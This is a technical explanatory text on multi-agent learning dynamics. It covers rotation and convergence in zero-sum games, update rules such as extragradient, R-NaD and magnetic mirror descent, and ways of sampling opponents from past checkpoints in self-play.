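Chaos here means that two runs with almost the same start move apart exponentially, and that the time for a small gap to double is at most proportional to $1/h^2$, where $h$ is the step size. Near the centre of matching pennies with $h = 0.1$, the gap doubles in about 140 steps. This property is weaker than the word "chaos" suggests, because even the $xy$ spiral has it, and a simple formula predicts that spiral exactly. Still, it is a reason not to expect two training runs with different random seeds to stop at the same point in a cycle.

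The average of play converges even while play itself circles. In the replicator equations, the log odds of $p$ change at the rate $2(2q-1)$. They return to their starting value after each lap, so $q$ must average exactly ½ over that lap. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that averages also converge for learners that take fixed steps in zero-sum games with two actions per player. Convergence can be faster when the players take turns updating. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, show that if some equilibrium uses every action and the steps are small, the average's error after $T$ alternating steps shrinks like $1/T$. The known guarantee for simultaneous steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$.

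But a trainer normally keeps the last checkpoint, not the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, to illustrate the problem. The average approaches equilibrium while each checkpoint stays maximally exploitable. Outside zero-sum games, even the average can fail to converge. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces this result to Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 found a simple game in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.

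### Potential and Hamiltonian parts

Most games combine rotation with ordinary improvement. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, give a way to separate them. Each player has a loss to minimise. Let $\xi$ be the vector that lists each player's gradient of their own loss, and let $H$ be its Jacobian. Then $H$ is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix:

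$$H = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(H + H^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(H - H^\top).$$

If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. The players' steps together descend a single function, as if they shared one objective, and gradient descent behaves as it does for a single learner. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the game is Hamiltonian, a name from the physics of systems that conserve energy. The conserved quantity is $\frac{1}{2}|\xi|^2$, which in the $xy$ game is half the squared distance from the equilibrium. The damped version of that game has both parts:

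$$H = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1 \\ -1 & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Zero-sum games are not always Hamiltonian. Suppose one player controls $x$ and minimises $x^2 + y^2$, while the other controls $y$ and maximises it. The game is zero-sum, but $x$ shrinks to zero while $y$ grows without bound, so the players' strategies don't rotate around an equilibrium.

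The split also applies only to the Jacobian. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that one generally cannot write the game itself as a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game. In games with finitely many actions, the payoffs do split into a potential part and a harmonic part. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) proves that continuous-time multiplicative weights is recurrent when only the harmonic part is present.

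### Cyclic payoffs and rotating learners

Rotation is a path that the parameters follow during training, and it depends on the update rule and the step size as well as on the game. It is easily confused with a payoff cycle, which is a relation among finished policies that holds regardless of how they were trained.

The $xy$ game has both. If each policy has its own $x$ and $y$, and two policies play each seat equally often, the policy $(x, y)$ scores $\frac{1}{2}(x'y - xy')$ on average against $(x', y')$. This is the disc game apart from scale and direction. The damping term adds a difference in ratings, with higher ratings for policies nearer the centre. Three policies spaced evenly around the centre still beat one another in a cycle, but a gradient learner that takes small enough steps spirals inwards to the equilibrium, so cyclic payoffs alone don't prevent convergence.

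Rotation may also occur without a payoff cycle. Actor-critic methods train one network to act and another to predict rewards, and Gidel and colleagues treat such systems as games. In principle, the two networks could keep circling as each adjusts to the other, even if the opponent never changed.

A payoff cycle shows up in matches between saved checkpoints but not in the plain self-play score, which averages zero in a symmetric game. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise warns against judging progress by the agents' rewards.

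Rotation is visible in measurements taken during training. In the $xy$ game, $x$ and $y$ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and the score oscillates around zero twice as fast. If both players update simultaneously, the oscillations grow. In poker, the same pattern might appear in how often the agent bluffs. The gradient also doesn't shrink, but noise can cause that too, so a steady turn in the gradient's direction is better evidence of rotation.

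Fluctuating losses don't necessarily mean that training is going badly. When Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on small photographs, the losses fluctuated wildly when the two networks were updated in turn, but stayed almost constant with their modified update. Image quality improved at a similar rate with both methods, and was only slightly better with the modified update by the end. The comparison is imperfect because the networks also differed in how they normalised their signals.

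A trainer who suspects rotation can check by repeating the run with half the step size. The scores between policies already saved stay the same, but each lap should take about twice as many updates. In the $xy$ game, halving $h$ from 0.1 to 0.05 also cuts the growth per lap from 37% to 17%.

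## Update rules whose final policy converges

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral in the $xy$ game but never reverse it. A trainer can instead average the policies over the whole run, base each update on the opponent's predicted next policy, or penalise a policy for moving away from a reference. Averaging has the simplest convergence proof, while the other two methods produce a single policy that the trainer can save and use.

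### Averaging over the run

The proof for averages depends on regret, which is how much more a player would have scored over the run by using the best single policy throughout. Let the players use policies $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$ and $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_T$, and let $J(\mu, \nu)$ be player 1's expected score, as before. Their regrets are

$$R_1 = \max_\mu \sum_t J(\mu, \nu_t) - \sum_t J(\mu_t, \nu_t), \qquad R_2 = \sum_t J(\mu_t, \nu_t) - \min_\nu \sum_t J(\mu_t, \nu).$$

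In a zero-sum game, the scores the players actually received cancel when the regrets are added. Playing $\mu$ once against each $\nu_t$ also earns the same expected total as playing it $T$ times against $\bar\nu$, the equal mixture of them all. The same holds for player 2, so

$$\text{exploitability of } (\bar\mu, \bar\nu) = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{2T}.$$

The averages therefore approach equilibrium whenever regret grows more slowly than $T$. Multiplicative weights with suitable step sizes has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, which gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to games in which many players meet in pairs and all their scores sum to zero.

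Averaging a table of probabilities is easy, but averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. Suppose a single parameter sets the log odds of showing heads, and it is 4 in one checkpoint and 0 in another. The two policies show heads 98% and 50% of the time, or 74% on average, but a network with the average parameter of 2 shows heads 88% of the time. Drawing a checkpoint at random before each game plays the average exactly, but requires storing every checkpoint from the run. Neural Fictitious Self-Play instead trains a second network to imitate the agent's past play. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method kept two data sets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

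Cai and colleagues found a way to make the average policy the final policy. Each player runs a hidden learner but plays the running average of the learner's policies. Because scores are linear in the opponent's policy, the feedback $\bar u_t$ in round $t$ is the average of the feedback $u_1, \dots, u_t$ that the player would have received against the opponent's hidden policies. The player recovers the latest term as $u_t = t\,\bar u_t - \sum_{k<t} u_k$ and passes it to the hidden learner. With $d$ actions per player, the error of the played policies shrinks like $\log d / T$ after $T$ rounds. But this method requires the exact expected score of every action and an exact average, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with networks.

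### Looking one step ahead

In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. In the $xy$ game, the trial point is $(x - hy,\; y + hx)$, and the actual step gives

$$x' = x - h(y + hx), \qquad y' = y + h(x - hy).$$

The player who chooses $x$ now responds to where $y$ is about to be, so they change direction earlier. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1 - h^2)^2 + h^2 = 1 - h^2 + h^4$. At $h = 0.1$ this factor is 0.9901, and after 100 steps the distance has fallen to 0.61 times its initial value. Ordinary simultaneous steps would have increased it to 1.64 times its initial value.

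Extragradient costs two gradient measurements per step. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it uses the last change in the gradient to predict the next:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2h y_t + h y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2h x_t - h x_{t-1}.$$

If the first step is an ordinary gradient step, the distance after 100 steps is again 0.61.

Both methods converge linearly in any one zero-sum matrix game, which means that the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. That factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. Take the score $\sigma xy$, with both numbers between −1 and 1. The squared distance now shrinks by a factor of $1 - h^2\sigma^2 + h^4\sigma^4$ per extragradient step. At $h = 0.1$, the distance halves in about 140 steps if $\sigma = 1$, but in about 1.4 million if $\sigma = 0.01$. Errors also matter less when $\sigma$ is small, because what a player can gain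 by deviating is proportional to $\sigma$ times the distance. After $T$ steps that gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sigma\, e^{-h^2\sigma^2 T/2},$$

which is largest at $\sigma = 1/(h\sqrt{T})$, where it equals $0.61/(h\sqrt{T})$. So however many steps a trainer takes, some game still has an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

*Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate in Smooth Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) proves that extragradient's last iterate converges at a rate of exactly $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, while the average of its iterates converges at $1/T$. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) establishes the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for both methods when the players' choices are constrained, as probabilities are. Accelerated versions, which also pull each step slightly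 towards the starting point, reach $1/T$ without averaging.

These guarantees require small steps, which can be a serious drawback in extensive-form games, where players move in sequence and may have hidden information. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that optimistic methods are often slow in these games in practice, and that larger steps can make the results worse in games such as Leduc poker, a poker game with a six-card deck.

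### Why fast convergence requires forgetting

A learner that predicts the next score can still converge slowly if it keeps a running total of all past scores. Optimistic multiplicative weights makes this prediction by counting the latest score twice. It eventually converges, but Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that this can take arbitrarily long, even when each player has only two actions. Their example has the following losses for the row player, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.

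| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ½ + δ | ½ |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player plays top with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, which is close to 1, and the column player plays left slightly less than half the time. Starting from uniform play, the column player first moves towards right, which makes top better for the row player. Once the row player almost always plays top, left is better for the column player, but only by about $\delta$ per round. The column player therefore takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to move back to the middle, while top builds up a large lead in the row player's totals.

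When left passes its equilibrium probability, bottom becomes the better action. The row player still keeps playing top, because new scores must first cancel top's earlier lead. The column player continues to shift towards left, against which top loses about ½ and bottom loses nothing. The players overshoot the equilibrium, and after about $1/\delta$ rounds they still have an error that doesn't shrink as $\delta$ gets smaller. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can guarantee convergence for this method with a fixed step size. In a simulation with $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of bottom fell to around $e^{-50}$, which was so low that the researchers had to calculate with 1,000 digits of precision.

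The optimistic gradient method avoids this problem because it resets the policy to valid probabilities after every step. Once top has probability 1, the method does not store further evidence in its favour, so the player can switch as soon as the scores change. A version that adds up all past gradients before making this correction fails in the same way as optimistic multiplicative weights. Cai and colleagues connect this to experience with poker, where regret matching⁺, which resets negative totals to zero, performs much better than the original regret matching despite similar regret guarantees.

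### Regularisation and R-NaD

Regularisation adds a penalty that keeps a policy random or close to a reference policy. In the $xy$ game, the damping term $\frac{a}{2}(x^2 - y^2)$ plays this role, and an ordinary gradient step becomes

$$x' = x - h(y + ax), \qquad y' = y + h(x - ay).$$

With $a = h$ this is exactly the extragradient step, so a penalty of strength 0.1 also reduces the distance to 0.61 after 100 steps. The two match only because the penalty in this game pulls towards the equilibrium. If the score is $(x-1)(y-1)$, extragradient converges to the equilibrium at $(1, 1)$, but the penalised players settle near $(1.09, 0.89)$. To remove this bias, the trainer must either gradually reduce the penalty to zero or keep updating the reference.

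Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, updates the reference. Perolat and colleagues developed the theory for it in 2020. Suppose player 1 chooses action $u$ with policy $\pi_1$, and player 2 chooses $w$ with policy $\pi_2$. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be their reference policies and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. Player 1's reward changes from $r(u, w)$ to

$$r(u, w) \;-\; \tau \log \frac{\pi_1(u)}{\rho_1(u)} \;+\; \tau \log \frac{\pi_2(w)}{\rho_2(w)},$$

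and player 2 receives the negative of this. The first term is the ordinary reward. The second charges player 1 for choosing an action with a higher probability than the reference gives it, and pays a bonus if the probability is lower. The third passes on the opponent's charge so that the game remains zero-sum. The method then works as follows.

1. Fix the reference policies and change the rewards as above.
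2. Let both players learn until they settle. In continuous time the replicator dynamics, which circle forever in the original matching pennies, now converge to a single point.
3. Make the settled policies the new references and repeat.

In a matrix game, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium in step 2 falls at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$. A stronger penalty speeds up each round but keeps the result closer to the old reference. In a sequential game, the rate also depends on how likely the opponent's moves and chance events are to lead to each decision.

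Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) illustrate the method on matching pennies in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, with $\tau = 0.2$ and initial reference policies that show heads 99.9% of the time. The first round below follows their example, and the next two come from solving the same equations again.

| Reference updates | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability |
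|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The 2020 theorem guarantees that this sequence reaches an equilibrium of the original game if the learner solves every penalised game exactly and every equilibrium uses all the actions. Perolat and colleagues conjectured that the second condition is unnecessary but could not prove it. That second condition fails even in Kuhn poker, where players never fold a King in equilibrium.

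A fading penalty was also tested with neural networks in Leduc poker. In the best run, the penalty weight $\tau$ fell from 1 to 0.05 and the policy reached an exploitability of 0.05, compared with 0.06 for Neural Fictitious Self-Play. Training could diverge when the final penalty was much smaller.

### DeepNash

In 2022, DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in any of about $10^{66}$ ways, and the opponent can see the pieces' positions but not their types. DeepNash learned entirely from self-play and used no look-ahead search. Its network estimated the value of each position and chose both the initial arrangement and the moves. Training followed the three R-NaD steps, but it ran for a fixed number of updates instead of waiting for the policy to settle, and it blended gradually from one reference to the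 next. DeepMind also removed very unlikely actions from the policy, because small probabilities of bad moves add up over a game that can last hundreds of moves.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games (84%) on the Gravon website, which put it third on both the 2022 and the all-time leaderboards. It also won over 97% of its games against eight earlier Stratego programs. A later program, Ataraxos, has overtaken it. DeepNash's results show that R-NaD can train a strong player in a very large game, but they don't show how close the policy was to equilibrium. Calculating exploitability in Stratego takes too much computation, and 50 games against people who had little time to study the program are only weak evidence of how exploitable it was.

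### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent puts the penalty directly into the policy update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write the new policy as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}[q_t(u)] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{h}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t) \right\}.$$

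Here $q_t(u)$ is the expected score of action $u$ against the opponent's current policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours actions that score well now. The second pulls the policy towards a reference $\rho$, called the magnet, with strength $\tau$. The third limits how far the policy can move in one update, and a smaller step size $h$ makes it stricter. The solution is

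$$\pi_{t+1}(u) \propto \left[\pi_t(u)\, \rho(u)^{\tau h}\, e^{h q_t(u)}\right]^{1/(1 + \tau h)}.$$

Without the penalty, this is ordinary multiplicative weights, which gives all past scores equal weight. The exponent reduces the influence of every past score at each step when the penalty is included. If $\tau = h = 0.1$, a score from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a new one.

With a uniform magnet, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's action probabilities are proportional to $e^{q(u)/\tau}$. A player with $d$ actions could gain at most $\tau \log d$ by deviating. Sokota and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the divergence from this equilibrium by at most $1/(1 + \tau h)$ if the step size $h$ is at most $\tau / L^2$, where $L$ measures how strongly each player's scores depend on the other's policy. Halving the penalty $\tau$ also halves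 the largest allowed step size, so convergence takes about four times as many steps.

The theorem covers matrix games and, for policies written as probabilities of whole sequences of actions, extensive-form games, both with exact feedback. Reinforcement learning programs instead choose an action at each decision, and Sokota and colleagues had experiments but no proof for that version. When they let the penalty fade or made the magnet follow the policy, exploitability kept falling in four small games. The method did as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard family of methods for solving poker, although an improved version of that, CFR⁺, did best. In Leduc poker, the method reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the 2020 forerunner of DeepNash needed 200,000.

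They also trained neural networks on two larger games, a small version of Hex and a version of tic-tac-toe, both with hidden moves. After 10 million steps, magnetic mirror descent was much harder to exploit than either Neural Fictitious Self-Play or PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. But the researchers tuned the step size and penalty of their own method and left the other two at default settings. Others have since repeated the comparison with tuned policy-gradient methods.

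### Learning from sampled payoffs

The rates so far assume a player learns the exact expected score of every action. Playing a game reveals only the payoff of the actions chosen. This is called bandit feedback, and it makes a converging final policy much harder to obtain than a converging average.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, use a small game to explain why the error falls more slowly when every policy played must be good than when only the average must be. In this game, player 2's equilibrium policy makes both of player 1's actions equally good. When player 2 uses that policy, player 1's payoffs contain no information about which of two very similar games they are playing. Suppose the games differ by $\varepsilon$ and player 2 is a distance $\delta$ from equilibrium. Each round then provides information in proportion to $(\delta\varepsilon)^2$, so telling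 the games apart takes about $T = 1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. If only the average has to be good, player 2 can stay far from equilibrium while player 1 learns, and the error falls like $T^{-1/2}$. If every policy played must have an error of at most $g$, then $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both limited to about $g$, so $T$ is about $1/g^4$ and the error falls like $T^{-1/4}$.

If only the expected error counts, large errors on a few rounds matter less. The players can then explore aggressively on a fraction $g$ of the rounds, with $g$ chosen so that $Tg \cdot g^2 = 1$, which gives an error of $T^{-1/3}$.

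It took several years to reach these limits. The first guarantee for the final policy under bandit feedback, in 2023, was a rate of $T^{-1/8}$, which Cai, Luo and colleagues improved to $T^{-1/5}$ with their running-average method. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability at every round. Its algorithm uses a fading penalty based on the logarithm of each action's probability. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, which keeps every action's probability positive. The same rate holds for extensive-form games, but the algorithm updates the whole game tree after every game, which is impossible for a game the size of Stratego.

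The $T^{-1/4}$ limit applies only to players who cannot see each other's actions. In self-play, the trainer runs both sides, so it can record both actions and estimate each entry of the payoff table. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to achieve a rate of $d^2/\sqrt{T}$. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the rate to $\sqrt{d/T}$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

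The table gives the best known rates for matrix games and the number of rounds needed at each rate to bring the two players' combined gain from deviating down to 0.01. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of actions, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows.

| What each player learns after a round | Error of the final policy | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
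| Expected score of every action | $1/T$ | 100 |
| Own payoff and the opponent's action | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10 thousand |
| Own payoff only, expected error | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1 million |
| Own payoff only, error with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |

Markov games, in which actions also determine what situation the players face next, add the problem of estimating future rewards. In October 2026, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* improved the convergence rate from about $T^{-1/9}$ to $T^{-1/4}$ for players who learn independently from one continuous run of play. The theorem assumes that play reaches every state from every other within a limited expected time, whatever policies the players use. Go doesn't satisfy this assumption even if a new game starts whenever one ends, because two players who always open in the same corner never reach most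 of the board's positions.

### What the theorems leave out

None of these theorems covers a neural network that learns from sampled games, which is how trainers use self-play in large games. The proofs rely on scores being linear in each player's probabilities, but scores are not linear in a network's weights. Changing the weights to improve play in one position also changes play in others. R-NaD's proof also requires the exact best policy for a penalised game at each stage, which trainers cannot compute in large games. For networks, the case for these methods depends on experiments such as those with DeepNash and magnetic mirror descent.

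Results for more than two players mostly require a special structure, such as the pairwise zero-sum games that Cai, Luo and colleagues study. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) concerns another special class, which includes some games that are not zero-sum. In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss, the regret argument fails at its first step because the players' scores no longer cancel. Converging to a Nash equilibrium would also protect a player less in these games, because the player can still do badly if the others follow a different equilibrium or if two opponents change their policies together.

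## Choosing opponents from past checkpoints

Even with a good update rule, a learner can start losing to earlier versions of itself that it once beat. The usual remedy is to save checkpoints during training and use them as opponents later. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, this way. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the danger "strategy collapse". The agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to defeat its previous version, so it loses its ability to handle other opponents.

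### Two causes of forgetting

One cause of forgetting is a cycle in the game, as in rock-paper-scissors, where scissors loses to rock no matter how skilled the player is. A DeepMind blog post quoted by Inverse uses "forgetting" in this sense and describes an agent "chasing its tail".

The other cause is overwriting, where training that improves a network's play in one situation makes it worse in another. This can happen because the network uses the same weights in every situation. If the current opponents never attack early, the network's defence against early attacks can decay, and no training game will correct it. In this case, a single policy could have kept the old defence while learning the new skills.

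To look for either problem, the trainer plays all the checkpoints against one another and sorts the results by age. If training steadily improves the policy, each checkpoint beats all the older ones. In a cycle, the results repeat in a pattern as the opponents get older, such as a win, a loss and a draw every three checkpoints in rock-paper-scissors. Overwriting is more likely to cause losses against checkpoints from one period, such as those that attacked early. These losses tend to get worse the longer the learner goes without meeting that style.

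The table alone may not show whether a learner loses to an old opponent because of overwriting or because of a cycle. In the disc game, a learner that has moved slowly three quarters of the way around the rim beats its recent versions and loses to its oldest ones, just as it might after overwriting. A better test is to copy the newest checkpoint and train the copy against the old opponent and the recent ones together. If the copy soon beats the old opponent again without doing worse against the others, the cause was overwriting. If it can improve against one opponent only by doing worse against another, the cause is probably a cycle.

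Playing against past checkpoints gives the network practice in skills it would otherwise lose. It also reduces the reward for switching to a strategy that beats only the latest version.

### Fictitious play

The theory behind this remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In fictitious play, a player best-responds to how often its opponent has chosen each move in the past. In a symmetric game, one learner can respond to its own history. The table shows such a learner playing rock-paper-scissors. The learner starts with rock and switches whenever another move is as good as its current one.

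| Rounds played | Times it has played rock, paper, scissors | Next choice | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | scissors | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | rock | 0.17 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | paper | 0.11 |
| 12 | 4, 5, 3 | scissors | 0.08 |

The learner still cycles, but after $T$ rounds the exploitability of its average play is $1/T$. A learner that keeps its current choice in a tie also converges, but more slowly. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that the averages converge in all two-player zero-sum games and in potential games with any number of players.

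In a game with several moves, an average of past policies has to account for how often each policy reaches a decision. Suppose one past policy always reaches a certain decision in poker and always bets there, while another reaches it in 10% of games and never bets. A player who picks one of the two at random before each game will bet on 1/1.1, or 91%, of visits to that decision, whereas averaging the two betting probabilities would wrongly give 50%. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver developed with Marc Lanctot in 2015, accounts for this difference by learning from whole games. It replaces the exact best response with reinforcement learning and the exact average with supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict recorded actions.

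### Neural Fictitious Self-Play

Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) uses a neural network for each of these two tasks. Each player is a separate agent with its own best-response network and average network. Training repeats four steps.

1. Before each game, the agent picks a network to play with. In the poker experiments it used the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise.
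2. The agent stores every move in a memory of recent experience. If it is using the best-response network, it also adds its actions to a long-term memory.
3. It trains the best-response network on the recent memory by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that follows each action.
4. It trains the average network to predict the actions in the long-term memory.

The long-term memory has a fixed size but has to represent the whole run, so NFSP fills it by reservoir sampling. Once a memory with room for $k$ entries is full, the $n$th entry of the run is added with probability $k/n$ and replaces a random old one. Every action from the run so far then has the same chance of being in memory.

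The agents can't always play their average networks, because they would then produce no best-response actions to learn from. Mixing in the best response also lets opponents react to how the average strategy is changing, much like optimistic updates that predict the opponent's next policy.

Heinrich and Silver tested these choices in Leduc poker. When they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of recent actions, training diverged. When the agents used the best-response network half the time, improvement stalled. Heinrich and Silver also trained agents by Q-learning alone while a separate network recorded their average play, but that average did not approach equilibrium. They argue that these agents learned from a narrow and rapidly changing set of situations, whereas an average policy changes slowly.

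In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game with fixed bet sizes, NFSP lost to the top three programs from a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths, and an expert at high-stakes online tables typically wins 40 to 60. NFSP therefore came close to the best programs even though it had no built-in poker strategy, but these matches did not measure its exploitability.

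NFSP converges slowly even in tiny games. In *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019), ordinary fictitious play converged in 200 iterations of matching pennies, while NFSP took more than 3,000. In rock-paper-scissors, NFSP took more than 10,000.

### Sampling from a recent window

Many trainers leave out the average network and load a random checkpoint as the opponent before each game. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a form of fictitious self-play, because the learner faces the average of its past policies. But the guarantee of fictitious play applies only to that average, and trainers usually keep the newest policy instead.

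In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues tested how far back to sample opponents. They trained simulated bodies to compete in games such as sumo, where each body tries to knock the other over or push it out of a ring. After $v$ updates, they drew opponents uniformly from versions $\delta v$ to $v$. Setting $\delta = 1$ uses only the latest version, and $\delta = 0$ uses the whole history. They trained four sumo agents for each body and played them against one another. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three, and the remaining games were draws.

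| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest 20% | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The two-legged humanoid did best when its opponents came from the newest half of its past checkpoints, while the four-legged ant did best with opponents from its whole history. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. They describe training against the latest version as the worst choice, but the margin is sometimes tiny, and the humanoid trained on its whole history lost slightly more often than the one trained only on the latest version. With one agent per setting, differences of a few points could easily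 be due to chance.

A window that covers the whole history also gives early checkpoints far more games in total than later ones. Suppose the learner saves a checkpoint after every game and samples opponents uniformly from all of them. By the time it has 500 checkpoints, it will have played the first about 6.8 times on average and the 250th only 0.7 times. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) worried that so many games against nearly random play would hold the learner back. They proposed sampling weights that fall with the square of a checkpoint's age, which roughly equalises the totals.

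Researchers compared several rules for choosing opponents on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. For each rule, they saved 100 checkpoints and played every pair against each other 30 times.

- Plain self-play produced a clear cycle.
- With opponents from the newest half of the history, the learner beat checkpoints inside the window but lost to those just outside it.
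- With opponents from the whole history, checkpoints beat most of their predecessors.
- With the weights that favour recent checkpoints, the cycle came back.

The last result makes sense because those weights give about 61% of games to the newest checkpoint and 15% to the one before it, which is close to plain self-play. Correcting the imbalance in total games therefore removed most of the protection against cycling.

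Hernandez and colleagues show only one run per rule, although they describe these runs as typical. They found that when each side could use the best mixture of its own checkpoints, those from plain self-play did at least as well as those from the other rules. The cycle had quickly produced good versions of rock, paper and scissors, the only strategies needed for a good mixture. A pool can therefore contain everything needed for strong play even though its newest member is easy to beat.

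### OpenAI Five's quality scores

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. It chose the past opponents by a quality score $q_i$, with the probability $s_i$ of selecting checkpoint $i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Every ten iterations, the trainer added the current policy to the pool and gave it the highest score of any existing member. When the learner lost to a past opponent, the scores stayed the same. When it won, the opponent's score fell:

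$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N s_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past opponents and $\eta = 0.01$.

The division by $s_i$ makes up for how often each opponent is chosen. If the learner beats checkpoint $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected drop per game against the pool is

$$s_i \times p_i \times \frac{\eta}{N s_i} = \frac{\eta\, p_i}{N}.$$

The score of a checkpoint that loses 90% of its games falls 1.8 times as fast as the score of one that loses half, even if the learner plays them at different rates. In a pool of 100, after about 25,000 games against past opponents, the chance of selecting the weaker checkpoint relative to the stronger one falls by a factor of 2.7.

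The weakness of this rule is that scores never rise. If the learner forgets how to beat an old checkpoint, that checkpoint becomes a more likely opponent only as the other scores fall. A large gap in scores can therefore delay the practice the learner needs.

The scores also roughly indicate progress. When OpenAI Five was improving quickly, old versions soon became useless as opponents and their scores dropped steeply. Later, the selection spread over many more past versions, which OpenAI took as a sign of slower improvement. A strategy cycle could also widen the selection, because old versions would keep winning games. A trainer who sees a wide spread should therefore check it against the table of checkpoint results.

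### Prioritised sampling

DeepMind used a more direct rule for AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes StarCraft as having a vast space of cyclic strategies, so it is useful for a learner to keep practising against whichever ones still beat it. In prioritised fictitious self-play, the probability of choosing checkpoint $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{f(p_i)}{\sum_j f(p_j)},$$

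where $p_i$ is the learner's current win rate against that checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues give two choices for $f$. One is a power of the loss rate, such as $(1-p)^2$, which favours the hardest opponents. The other is $p(1-p)$, which favours opponents of similar strength.

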